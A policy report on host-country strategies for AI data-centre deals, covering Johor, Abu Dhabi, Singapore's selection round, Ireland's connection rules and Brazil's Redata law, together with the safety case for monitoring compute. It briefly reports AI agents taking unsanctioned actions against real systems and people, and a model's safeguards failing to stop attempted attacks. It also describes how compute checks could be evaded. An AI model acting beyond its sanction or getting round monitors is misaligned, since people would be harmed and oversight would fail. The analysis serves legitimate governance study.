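Malaysia's data centre build-out in Johor, the state across the water from Singapore, grew out of many separate investments rather than one big deal. Land, electricity and Singapore's pause on new data centres helped. One of the early investments was a $4.3 billion partnership between Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL in December 2023. The government offered permits, grid connections and tax incentives, and the companies brought capital and customers, many of them Chinese. These were ordinary commercial contracts and permits, which bind both sides more firmly than most agreements that presidents sign.

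Johor had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021. By 2025 it had several hundred megawatts in operation, well more than the campus in Abu Dhabi.

Malaysia had no assurance about access to chips. In July 2025 it tried to meet American concerns about smuggling by requiring a permit, with thirty days' notice, for anyone who exports or tranships advanced American chips. But the American rule of November 2026 still put Malaysia on the list of countries whose own companies need a licence. The data centre buildings will stay, but Malaysian companies may find it harder to fill them with chips.

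A formal agreement with Washington would probably have made little difference unless it specified chips and quantities, as Qatar's does. Singapore had signed several agreements and still ended up on the same list.

### Britain

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. The governments promised to do joint research and approve nuclear reactors faster. American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain to coincide with the deal, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Three months later the US government suspended work on the deal because it wanted concessions on other trade matters.

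The best-known site is in Loughton, a town north-east of London. Nscale, a British data-centre company, plans to install about 23,000 GB300 chips there for Microsoft, in a 50 MW building that could later expand to 90 MW. Nscale first said the site would open in late 2026, but in early 2026 it was still a scaffolding yard, and the chips will not be running there this year.

OpenAI's British project, Stargate UK, has not gone well either. Leicht classed it as a narrow deal from the start, and in April 2026 OpenAI put it on hold, citing energy prices and regulation. Both obstacles existed before Britain signed. Electricity was already expensive and grid connections were slow, and a memorandum between governments does not add grid capacity.

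### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI started its OpenAI for Countries programme in May 2025, and Stargate UAE was the first project. Its other agreements are mostly much smaller. Leicht remarked in late 2025 that OpenAI seemed excited to engage in just about any deal, so an agreement with it is weak evidence of a country's bargaining power.

Chile joined on 17 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that the science ministry and OpenAI signed a memorandum to explore using AI in the ministry's paperwork, train civil servants, and give startups technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and draw up a first work plan. The memorandum is not binding and does not commit anyone to invest or buy anything. The two sides will decide later what each provides. The American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department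 now calls the American SI Exports Program, backs the memorandum.

Chile has therefore received nothing so far, but it has given up very little. It made no purchase guarantee like the one that stalled Kenya's project and, unlike Trinidad and Tobago, has no cheap gas at stake. The risk is that the joint team will later design the ministry's procedures around one company's products before anyone has compared them with others. Chile could use its own AI plan, which has 177 actions across 14 ministries, to decide what to ask for.

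In May 2026, Malta agreed to give its citizens free access to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. People can use it immediately, and the government can drop it later without being left with an empty data centre. But the deal gives Malta no computing power and few new skills beyond what people learn by using the chatbot.

### Announced and delivered capacity

| Deal | Date | Binding? | Capacity announced | State in early December 2026 |
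|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | May 2025 | Framework no, licences and contracts yes | 5 GW, of which Stargate UAE is 1 GW | 200 MW built, testing under way |
| Saudi Arabia, HUMAIN | May 2025 | Investment pledge no, licences and contracts yes | Over 6 GW, of which Oxagon is 1.5 GW | First 100 MW at Oxagon under construction |
| Malaysia, Johor | From 2023 | Yes, commercial contracts and permits | No single figure | Several hundred MW running |
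| Britain, Loughton | 2025 | Memorandum no, company contracts yes | 50 MW | Not open |
| Chile, OpenAI | November 2026 | No | None | None |

The UAE has built 200 MW of the 5 GW campus it announced, or 4%, but the first phase is roughly on the normal Emirati schedule. The first two buildings were ready about 19 months after the announcement, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the normal time at 22 months. The full 5 GW is doubtful. At 200 MW every 19 months, the campus would take about forty years. Builders can work on many buildings at once, but they would still have to speed up enormously, during or just after a war, and with a new design.

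Britain's delay also looks fairly ordinary on the same estimates. A typical British project takes 34 months, so one that Nscale announced in January 2025 would open around November 2027, which makes the promised opening in late 2026 unusually early.

The useful figure for negotiators in an announcement is the capacity that already has a site, power, financing and chip licences. That was probably a few hundred megawatts in Abu Dhabi and zero in Chile.

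### What did signing early win?

Much of what these countries received would probably have come to them anyway. Amazon opened data centres in the UAE in 2022, well before the campus deal, because it had customers there. Johor's data-centre industry grew without any agreement between governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have similar wealth and energy and signed in the same week, so the signing date can't explain why the UAE is more than a year ahead in construction at its main site. The UAE's G42 already had an experienced data-centre builder, and it had begun to drop Chinese equipment for its partnership with Microsoft under the Biden administration.

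Qatar is a rough test of what a country loses by signing later. It promised large investments in 2025 but signed its chip agreement only in November 2026, eighteen months after the UAE's framework. Its money still secured it up to 300,000 chips, enough for around 600 MW.

The UAE gained time. On the Carnegie figures, a year's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW data centre about $543 million, so an eighteen-month head start would be worth about $1.6 billion on the first 200 MW and about $8 billion on the whole of Stargate UAE. That money goes to the owners and tenants, only some of whom are Emirati. These sums are rough because the estimate is for an American site, and the war has probably already shortened the head start.

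The UAE may also have gained a year of attention from US officials, and IFP doubts that they can give dozens of other countries as much. This is the best argument for having signed in 2025, but it mostly applies to countries that officials already considered worth that attention.

Signing early did not protect countries. The June 2026 cut-off also applied to customers in the UAE, and when President Trump threatened in November to tax American data centres abroad, he made no exception for countries that had signed early. The UAE had already given up the Chinese suppliers it could otherwise have turned to.

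A country with neither a wealth fund nor spare gigawatts should not expect to repeat the Emirati deal by signing quickly. Leicht says that ambitious exporters don't turn to such importers first by default, and the small agreements with Chile and Malta fit that. He adds that these countries can keep up cheaply by working out what kind of deal exporters want and helping to create it. The terms matter more to them than the speed of signing. Malta got a service that its citizens can use now, and Chile kept its freedom to choose. Either seems better than promising to buy a data centre's output for ten years in order to be early.

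## What have countries that waited or set conditions received?

A country that doesn't sign early can do at least four different things, and the word *holdout* covers all of them.

- In a *refusal*, the government turns down a particular deal or term, as Kenya did when Microsoft asked for a purchase guarantee.
- In a *pause*, it stops approving new projects of a certain kind, whoever proposes them.
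- In a *competitive selection*, it decides how much capacity to allow and picks the best proposals.
- With a *conditional permit*, it lets anyone build who meets published conditions.

A pause is riskier than a refusal because it puts every project at risk rather than one. Holding a selection makes companies bid against each other, whereas a host that wants a data centre usually has to bid against other hosts. Conditional permits are predictable, but they give a company no reason to offer more than the conditions require.

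### Singapore

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used a lot of the small island's land and electricity. It opened a pilot selection round in 2022 and awarded 80 MW in 2023, according to Caillavet (2025) in *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*. News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* gives 2026 as the opening date for the first phase of a 20 MW project from that round, seven years after the pause began.

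Singapore's government opened a second round of data centre proposals in December 2025, for at least 200 MW. *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026), a fact sheet from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), reports that the government received more than 20 proposals. On 21 August 2026 it provisionally gave 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres. If every proposal had asked for 50 MW, total demand would have been at least 1 GW, five times the minimum on offer.

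EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the minimum terms. At least half of the power must come from approved green sources, such as biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen or solar panels built into walls. For every 100 units of electricity the computers use, cooling and everything else may use at most 25. Applicants also had to propose research, training or partnerships with local companies. The winners promised to exceed the minimum sustainability requirements and will build on Jurong Island, where the state is developing a low-carbon data-centre park.

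Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* notes that the environmental terms are stricter than those in the pilot round. This suggests waiting didn't weaken Singapore's position, though some of the improvement probably came from better cooling technology. The green power term may be the hardest to meet, because low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia are scarce and expensive. The research promises are hard to judge because the fact sheet gives no amounts.

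Singapore was able to wait because it already had plenty of data centres, about 1.4 GW by 2024. Many undersea cables land there, so companies still wanted to come when it reopened. Its timing was also lucky, because if it had handed out the capacity in 2020, ordinary cloud companies would have taken it before the AI boom made each megawatt so valuable.

Much of the investment that Singapore turned away went to neighbouring Johor, in Malaysia, though cheaper land and power would have drawn some of it there anyway. A later wave came because Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. Asia Times reports that many Chinese firms then rushed to build in Singapore and Malaysia.

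If Singapore's pause meant forgoing 500 MW of data centres, it lost about 550 permanent jobs, judging by staffing in Virginia. Those data centres would have used about 4 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 7% of the country's electricity. Singapore also lost tax revenue, which is harder to estimate. Its own companies could still use computing in Johor, which is close enough that the extra network delay hardly matters. Few countries have a neighbour that would let them refuse data centres and lose so little.

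### Singapore's restraint and the American licence rule

Singapore limited data centres at home, but the American chip rule of November 2026 still applies to local operators there, while exempting American ones.

Washington was worried about companies such as Megaspeed, which is headquartered in Singapore and has built data centres across Southeast Asia, including a large one under construction in Johor. Singapore kept the data centres out but remained the company's base. Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the home affairs ministry says it had been investigating suspected chip fraud and got little help from the US Justice Department and the FBI despite repeated requests. Singapore is on the list even though it can't easily be accused of ignoring the problem.

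Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, asked for an exception a day after the announcement, according to Ng (2026) in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

The rule may also change the value of the selection round. Digital Realty and Equinix are American, while Keppel is Singaporean. All of them mostly rent space to customers who bring their own computers, so an American customer can probably still install advanced chips in any of the four buildings. A Singaporean AI company renting space in the same building will need a licence to do so. Singapore's government chose the builders carefully, but Washington now has more influence over who can install chips there.

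### Ireland

Ireland's pause came from its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, not from a government seeking better terms. In November 2021 the regulator told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this suited the needs of the electricity system. The regulator denied imposing a moratorium, and government policy opposed one, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* concludes that the criteria amounted to one in practice.

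Ireland's pause slowed new projects more than it slowed electricity use. Data centres used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Their share rose because companies that already had connections kept expanding.

The regulator's final policy of 12 December 2025 replaced the pause with conditions. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains that they apply to data centres above 10 MVA (about 10 MW), which must provide new generation they can turn on when needed, on site or nearby, and new renewables for at least 80% of their annual demand. The generators must also supply the wider electricity market, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025), and the grid companies must consider whether the area is short of power. An operator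 that meets the other conditions might therefore still have trouble connecting in Dublin.

Meeting these terms would cost about $560 million for a 100 MW data centre, or 14% of the $4 billion that an equipped AI data centre of this size costs. Running at 90% of capacity, the data centre would use about 790,000 MWh a year. Covering 80% of that would take about 206 MW of wind turbines, assuming they produce 35% of their maximum output on average. At $2 million per megawatt, the turbines would cost about $410 million. Another 100 MW of gas generation or batteries, at $1.5 million per megawatt, would cost $150 million. The operator or its partner would recover much of this spending because the power plants it owns earn money.

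By Carnegie's figures, a year's delay costs the owner of such a site about as much as meeting the conditions, so the operator should accept them if doing so gets the site connected a year sooner. Building the wind farms may itself cause delay and cancel that gain, but the policy reduces this risk by allowing several years to meet the renewable requirement.

O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, call the policy a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. Ireland has gained a rule that requires each new data centre to bring power with it, but it has not yet gained the power. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) makes clear that the policy covers only new applications. Most existing demand therefore stays as it is.

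Ireland could wait because it already hosted many large data centres and the European headquarters of several American technology companies, inside the EU market. How much investment it lost is unclear, since companies rarely announce projects they decided not to propose. Some of it may have gone to other European cities with customers nearby. AI training can take place much farther from customers, and Clifford Chance's *Data Centres & AI Compute Infrastructure Insights 2026* (2026) warns that slow approvals may push it to more flexible countries.

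### Google's Cerrillos site in Chile

In Chile, residents and a court held out against a $200 million Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, which got its first permit in early 2020. According to Semafor's *Chile Google data center gets permit partially revoked*, the original design would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, about as much as 30,000 people use at 250 litres each. Santiago was in a long drought, and the municipality and some residents went to court.

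In February 2022 Google proposed replacing its water-based cooling towers with air cooling, which would need no groundwater. The municipality and 13 residents then withdrew from the case (Climate Case Chart, *Municipality of Cerrillos (Google Data Center) v. Evaluation Commission*), and one resident continued alone. In February 2024 the environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to take climate change into account (Reuters, *Chile partially pulls Google data center permit, seeks tougher environmental checks*, 2024). That September Google dropped the approval process and said it would start again on the same site with an air-cooled design (bne IntelliNews, *Google scraps $200mn Chile data centre plan over environmental concerns*, 2024).

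The opponents won their main demand two years before the ruling, while the case was still running. The ruling made the environmental review more thorough and helped send the project back to the beginning. Air cooling usually uses more electricity, but saving enough drinking water for 30,000 people is a real gain in a drought, and Chile got it without paying Google anything.

Chile could bear the delay partly because Google already ran a data centre elsewhere in Santiago. But nobody planned the delay as a bargaining strategy, and a company can't negotiate with a court. Such delays could lead investors to see a host's permits as unreliable. The case doesn't seem to have deterred every investor, since OpenAI signed its memorandum with Chile in November 2026, but the memorandum doesn't commit anyone to build.

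### Brazil

Brazil attaches conditions to Redata, its tax break for data centres. The government introduced Redata in a 2025 provisional measure, which expired without a vote in Congress, and then put the same content into an ordinary bill that became Law 15.504 on 16 September 2026. Senado Federal's *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026) describes the main benefit as a five-year suspension of import duty and several federal taxes on equipment. The government expects to give up about 5.2 billion reais (roughly $1 billion) in tax revenue in 2026 and about 1 billion reais in each of the next two years.

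In return for tax incentives, a company must cover all its electricity demand from renewable or low-emission sources. It must also reserve a share of its capacity for the Brazilian market, according to Correio do Povo's *Entenda o que muda com a lei que dá incentivos fiscais*. The reserved share is the more valuable condition for a country that wants computing for its own firms. The energy condition probably costs operators little, since most of Brazil's electricity already comes from hydropower, wind and solar.

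Late changes in the Senate left the energy condition and the import duty relief vague. Queiroz (2026), in *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas*, explains that senators replaced "clean" energy with "low-emission" energy. They did not accept an amendment on natural gas, but one senator mentioned hydrocarbons while defending the new wording. The duty relief now applies to equipment without "equivalent national production", and officials have to decide what counts as equivalent. Jornal de Brasília's *Redata aguarda regras sobre energia e importação após sanção de Lula* (2026) reports that in late September officials had still not issued the rules on energy and imports, and that companies and state governments were lobbying over them.

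Brasscom, Brazil's technology industry association, says taxes made digital infrastructure there up to 30% more expensive than the international average. If so, Brazil was removing a disadvantage created by its own taxes rather than setting terms from a strong position. Brasscom also says Brazil's deficit in computing and information services reached $7.9 billion in 2025, and treats this as demand that local data centres could partly meet.

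*Redata encontra fila de mais de 56 GW por energia* (Machado da Costa, 2026) reports that companies have requested more than 56 GW of power for data centres in Brazil, and that the state energy planner is trying to work out which projects are real. Most can't be real, because at $40 billion per gigawatt they would cost about $2.2 trillion, roughly what Brazil's economy produces in a year. The government's forecast is far lower. If the taxes add 30% to the cost of equipment, $1 billion of relief covers about $3.3 billion of spending, or less than 100 MW.

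The queue can still cost Brazil money. São Paulo alone already needs 1.6 billion reais of new transmission lines for the expansion, and electricity customers may have to pay for those lines if the projects are never built. A non-refundable deposit for each megawatt requested would remove many of the speculative projects.

The American licence rule may also determine who benefits from Redata. Brazil is one of the five listed countries, so an American cloud company can get both the tax relief and the chips, while a Brazilian competitor gets the tax relief but has to apply for the chips.

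### India

India's terms are lighter. The twenty-year tax holiday in its February 2026 budget requires a foreign cloud company to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. India can then tax the reseller's profits, while sales to the rest of the world go untaxed. Since 2018 the central bank has also required payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India, which creates demand for local data centres without a subsidy.

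Only governments with large markets can make such demands. The demands don't seem to have deterred Microsoft, which committed $17.5 billion after the payment rule had been in force for years. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 440 MW of data centre capacity.

India has also built its own alternative. Yotta, an Indian company, runs more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Computer Weekly, and supplies over half the computing for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to develop Indian models. Washington licensed more than twice as many chips, and newer ones, for G42 in one batch. But an Indian ministry can use Yotta's chips today, and the government didn't have to promise investment in the United States to get them.

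### Early signers and holdouts compared

| Country | Approach | Capacity | Main terms won | US licence for its own companies' advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Early political deal | 200 MW built, in testing | Chips for G42, local AI services | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | Early political deal | 100 MW under construction | Chips for HUMAIN | Yes |
| Malaysia | Early commercial growth | Several hundred MW running | Few | Yes |
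| Singapore | Pause, then selection | About 1.4 GW by 2024, plus 200 MW allocated in 2026 | Green power, efficiency, local research | Yes |
| Ireland | Pause, then conditional permits | Growth mainly from older connections | New power plants with each new data centre | No |
| Chile (Cerrillos) | Court case | Nothing under the original permit | No groundwater for cooling | No |
| Brazil | Conditions on tax relief | Over 56 GW requested, most of it doubtful | Low-emission power, capacity for the local market | Yes |
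| India | Conditions on tax relief and data | 16,000 chips at one local company | Local resellers, local storage of payment data | No |

The early signers are ahead on new capacity, mostly because of Malaysia. The UAE's lead over Singapore is smaller than it looks, since Singapore has allocated as much new capacity as the UAE has built and had far more to begin with. But Singapore's new 200 MW has not been built yet, and if it takes as long as the pilot project, it will open around 2029.

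The holdouts did better on the burdens of hosting, such as power and water use. They bargained with companies that needed their sites, and got terms that companies can deliver. The Gulf states won chips, which they needed the US government's permission to import. No holdout won a guarantee of chips or models in return for its site. A government that wants both good hosting terms and access to chips or models therefore has to run two negotiations, and being strict in one seems to help little in the other.

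When a country signed an agreement has little effect on its risk of being cut off. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule restored an older licence requirement for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. The countries whose companies need licences include both early signers and holdouts. The countries whose companies don't need them are also mixed, since Britain signed a memorandum in 2025 and Ireland didn't. Where Washington thinks chips might leak to China explains the list much better. In June 2026, customers in all of these countries lost access to Claude Fable 5 on the same day.

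These comparisons rest on very few cases, and the countries chose their own strategies. Singapore and Ireland could pause because they already had large data-centre industries, and India could set conditions because companies wanted its customers. If they did well, these advantages may explain it better than waiting or setting conditions does. Kenya has neither advantage, and its refusal probably lost it a data centre that would have mattered far less to Singapore. Some of the delays also had causes other than strategy. Ireland's came from a regulator worried about blackouts, Chile's from a lawsuit, and part of Brazil's from a provisional measure that expired before Congress voted on it.

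It is also too early to judge most of the results. Singapore made its latest awards less than four months ago, Brazil's law is even newer, and Ireland's rules have been in force for about a year, less time than it takes to build a data centre. None of these countries is the most useful case, which would be a small country with few data centres that paused, reopened on stricter terms and still attracted companies.

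## Which strategy is better for global AI safety?

Ireland and Singapore set conditions on data centres mainly to protect their own grids and land. A host country's choices can also make AI safer or more dangerous for people elsewhere. Safety here means fewer catastrophic accidents, less misuse and theft of models, less racing between developers, and less unchecked concentration of power. A single deal can improve safety in one of these ways and worsen it in another.

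Accidents are already happening on a small scale. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

### Safety arguments for signing early

Quick deals may keep buyers with suppliers who test their models and watch for misuse. When a ministry uses a closed model over the internet, the developer can spot suspicious requests, repair a safeguard or cut off a customer. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model running on the customer's own servers. When government testers tried Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a CNAS report, Janet Egan writes that the country that deploys the most compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. She wants the United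 States to offer its partners plenty of compute below the frontier, while training the strongest models at home and in its closest allies.

These arguments support access deals much more than siting deals. A government that buys ChatGPT is a monitored customer even if it hosts no data centre, while a government that hosts a large one may run open-weight models there, as many national projects do. The testing is also limited, because the British institute examines only the models that companies choose to submit and cannot make a company change one.

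An early deal might also give defenders strong tools. Leicht expects in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that harm from misuse may appear first in middle powers, because criminals will see their rich populations as targets and their governments pay less attention to AI. A bank or hospital is much safer if it finds the flaws in its own software before attackers do. But defenders need early access to new models to do this, and Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective.

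The June 2026 cut-off supports him, since early signers lost access along with everyone else and approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A guarantee of continued access for critical users would protect people better than an early signature, though the US government would have to agree to it.

### Theft, smuggling and the race

Each site that stores a frontier model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, grades the protection of weights from level 1 to level 5. According to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), no company in 2024 had reached level 3, which is needed to stop criminal groups and insiders. Companies' security has probably improved since then, but so have the attackers' tools.

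If each site had a 2% chance a year of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft in five years would be about 10% with one site and 64% with ten. The 2% is invented, and real sites are not independent, since they may share software and staff. Still, one theft is enough, because nobody can recall a copied model. The danger also depends on the model, and is small if anyone can already download one that is as good. This supports Brookings' case-by-case approach. Some sites are also exposed to war, as the drone attacks in the Gulf showed.

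Chips can also be smuggled. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found smuggling to be relatively small, but Epoch AI's later estimate of smuggling into China makes that hard to believe.

According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) published during the Gulf negotiations, exporting tens of thousands of chips over two to three years was a manageable risk if the main concern was to keep frontier development in the United States. That many chips could still support nuclear weapons modelling or advanced intelligence analysis, but many buyers can already rent as much computing power over the internet. The 35,000 chips that Washington has licensed for G42 are within that range, but the 500,000 a year in the draft Emirati agreement would far exceed it, even if the limit should be higher now that frontier clusters have grown.

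Extra capacity may also speed up the race between developers, though few hosts are large enough to matter. Belfield's paper projects that a frontier training run in 2030 could need 5 GW, which is the entire planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. A 100 MW site in Kenya would supply 2% of that. If the operator would otherwise have built the same site in Texas, the deal only moves capacity. Such deals add to total capacity only where power is the bottleneck.

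For these reasons, signing an access deal quickly is probably good for safety on balance, while most of the danger comes from rushing to build gigawatt campuses for training. Most late-adopting states can sign only access deals.

### Holding out for safety terms

A host country with electricity ready for a data centre could ask the operator for the results of safety evaluations, reports of serious incidents and a right to inspect the site. These terms would cost the operator little. By Carnegie's figures, a week's delay costs the owner of a 100 MW data centre about $10 million, whereas ten inspectors paid $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year. But the operator can grant only what it controls, such as access to the chips and the customer records. The model usually belongs to a tenant, and the US government might object to foreign officials examining it. Inspecting the site is therefore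 a much more realistic demand than testing the model.

One objection to holding out is that demand will move to unmonitored models. This hardly applies to a country that refuses a data centre, because its people can keep using American models over the internet. The objection is more serious for a government that refuses an access deal, since its ministries may install open-weight models instead. In *Chips for Peace*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) also expects any safety agreement to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer conditions.

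Another objection is that a company can replace a lone host. Belfield calls a country that attracts developers with lax rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. He thinks states with stricter rules would refuse to sell it chips. That depends on the United States caring about the host's safety rules, but its current conditions on chip sales are mostly about keeping chips from China. A few neighbouring countries that agreed on the same short list of safety terms would be harder to avoid than one country, as they would be in bargaining over price.

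Concerns about concentration of power can support either strategy. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose a country's economy, culture and politics to decisions made elsewhere. An early deal that excludes other suppliers deepens that dependence. But Forethought points out that AI companies with secure data centres abroad have a better bargaining position with the US government, so hosting can limit the power of a single state. Whether that is reassuring depends on the host, since a frontier campus in a Gulf monarchy moves some power from Washington to a government that its citizens can't vote out.

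Refusing deals altogether is also dangerous. *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* warns that countries that fall far behind may start conflicts while they still have an advantage or, if they have a place in the chip supply chain, use it to halt AI development. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that middle powers be willing to turn to China if the United States refuses them access. That might restrain the United States, but it would also intensify the AI race.

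### How a host could act as a checking point

Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that governments use data-centre operators as intermediaries. The operators would keep records of who uses the chips, verify what AI companies report about their computing, and cut off companies that break the rules.

A rule might require companies to declare any training run above 10^26 operations. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in training, so a run of that size would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips working for 100 days. A data-centre operator knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it could easily flag such a job, but a customer could evade the check by splitting the work between several operators. The limit would also become less effective as algorithms improve. At the current pace, a developer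 could reach the same capability two years later with an eighth of the computing.

The host can check some things without the operator's help:

- *Electricity and traffic.* Through the grid connection, the host can see how much power a site draws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lists power draw, heat and network bandwidth as clues to what a data centre is doing. They are only clues, and the draft would have operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.
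- *Random inspections.* If someone has tampered with 1% of the chips, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 30,000 chips or 300,000. Belfield suggests limiting inspections to random samples, partly to protect trade secrets.
- *Location.* A chip can answer a coded question that only it can answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that smugglers had moved 4,000 km farther away would reply at least 40 milliseconds late.
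- *Records at the network link.* *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence where a data centre connects to the outside world. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from data, which lets a checker confirm later that a record is genuine. This method gives raw evidence of how the computers were used, but it can't find chips that nobody declared.

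*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form, with short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

The legal and political problems are harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways to verify and enforce agreements through hardware, assesses only their technical feasibility and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. A host country would face all three. For example, an American operator may have to choose between obeying the US government and obeying the host's.

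A neutral host could be useful to both superpowers, since each would distrust the other's inspectors. Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control for years. But once a host has promised Washington to exclude Chinese technology, Beijing no longer sees it as neutral.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Hosts would find it easier to make safety demands if their own laws already contained them. To see which jurisdictions have such rules, Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, up to 30 July 2026. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI that covered assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning certain uses or abilities, or reporting serious incidents. They read the original texts, had outside experts check the results for each jurisdiction, and recorded where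 they had searched and found nothing.

One study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents from twenty jurisdictions. Only 85 (22%) are binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten of the jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

The gaps are in the areas that matter most for a host:

- Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and two of those reach the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's framework act, although the study's abstract counts only the EU. In 90 of the 136, companies or agencies may assess themselves.
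- Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, such as a safety institute. Only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.
- Only 27 provisions deal with reporting serious incidents, and only three of these set both a deadline and a penalty. Outside the EU, no developer has a binding duty to report.
- More than half of the 127 bans do not mention how anyone would detect a breach. One concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking.

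Some of the strictest proposals come from countries with small AI industries. Bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile would require developers to evaluate their models, but none had passed.

The study records what texts require, which can differ from what people do. For example, Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies treat ministry guidance as an order. The researchers also left out defence and national security, and they built their categories partly from the EU's own rules, which makes the EU look more complete. Even so, the finding about evaluation bodies seems solid, because whether a safety institute has legal powers is a yes-or-no question.

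Leicht thinks middle powers should stop trying to govern how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that the EU keeps delaying its AI Act, that developers can ask Washington to help them resist burdensome rules, and that no US government will let foreigners dictate its AI policy. He also thinks the attempt does harm, because it leads Americans to see AI safety as a foreign project and voters elsewhere to see it as a sacrifice of their national interest. He wants safety advocates to work on resilience to misuse and on national AI strategy instead.

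Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries have already done much of what he recommends. These countries' rules mostly cover how hospitals, banks, platforms and ministries use AI, and rarely how developers train it. Schwab and colleagues also report disagreement over whether strict rules in one large market can still change a model everywhere. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documents for Europe. The other points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

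Leicht's argument is convincing for laws that try to control AI development from abroad, and the allies' helplessness in June 2026 supports it. It is weaker against safety terms in a hosting contract, because the government would be setting conditions for a site on its own land, as it does for water or noise. The company could also refuse and build elsewhere. A host that demanded a say over the training itself would soon meet the resistance Leicht describes.

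### Trading access for safety commitments

The usual model for exchanging access for safety is the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts how the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent this.

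Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement". Chip makers would first give every advanced chip an identity number and record each sale in a registry. Sellers would then be responsible for missing chips, with random audits as a check, and new chips would have built-in security features. Finally, members would refuse to sell large quantities of chips to any state whose safety rules an international AI agency had not approved. The threat of refusal would last because chips go out of date within a few years, so no country could stockpile them.

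O'Keefe would offer further benefits to the countries that accept the rules, which might include cheaper access to frontier models, reserved computing power, help in adapting models to local needs, or cash. He wants these countries to shape the offer from the start, since many in the Global South think nuclear cooperation delivered less than it promised.

The Diffusion Rule was a partial attempt at this. According to a separate Carnegie Endowment article (2025), it gave other governments an incentive to adopt American standards and protections in return for chips. The rule did not last long enough to show whether they would.

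The nuclear bargain may not work for AI because AI has no clear line between peaceful and dangerous use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or reprocessed plutonium (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), so the United States can help nearly fifty countries with nuclear energy and ask them to give up bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing. But the chips that translate hospital letters can also run a model that writes hacking tools.

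Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers move chips, Chinese companies may learn to make them, and better software needs fewer of them. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, but AI becomes more useful gradually, so it is hard to define when a state has broken an agreement.

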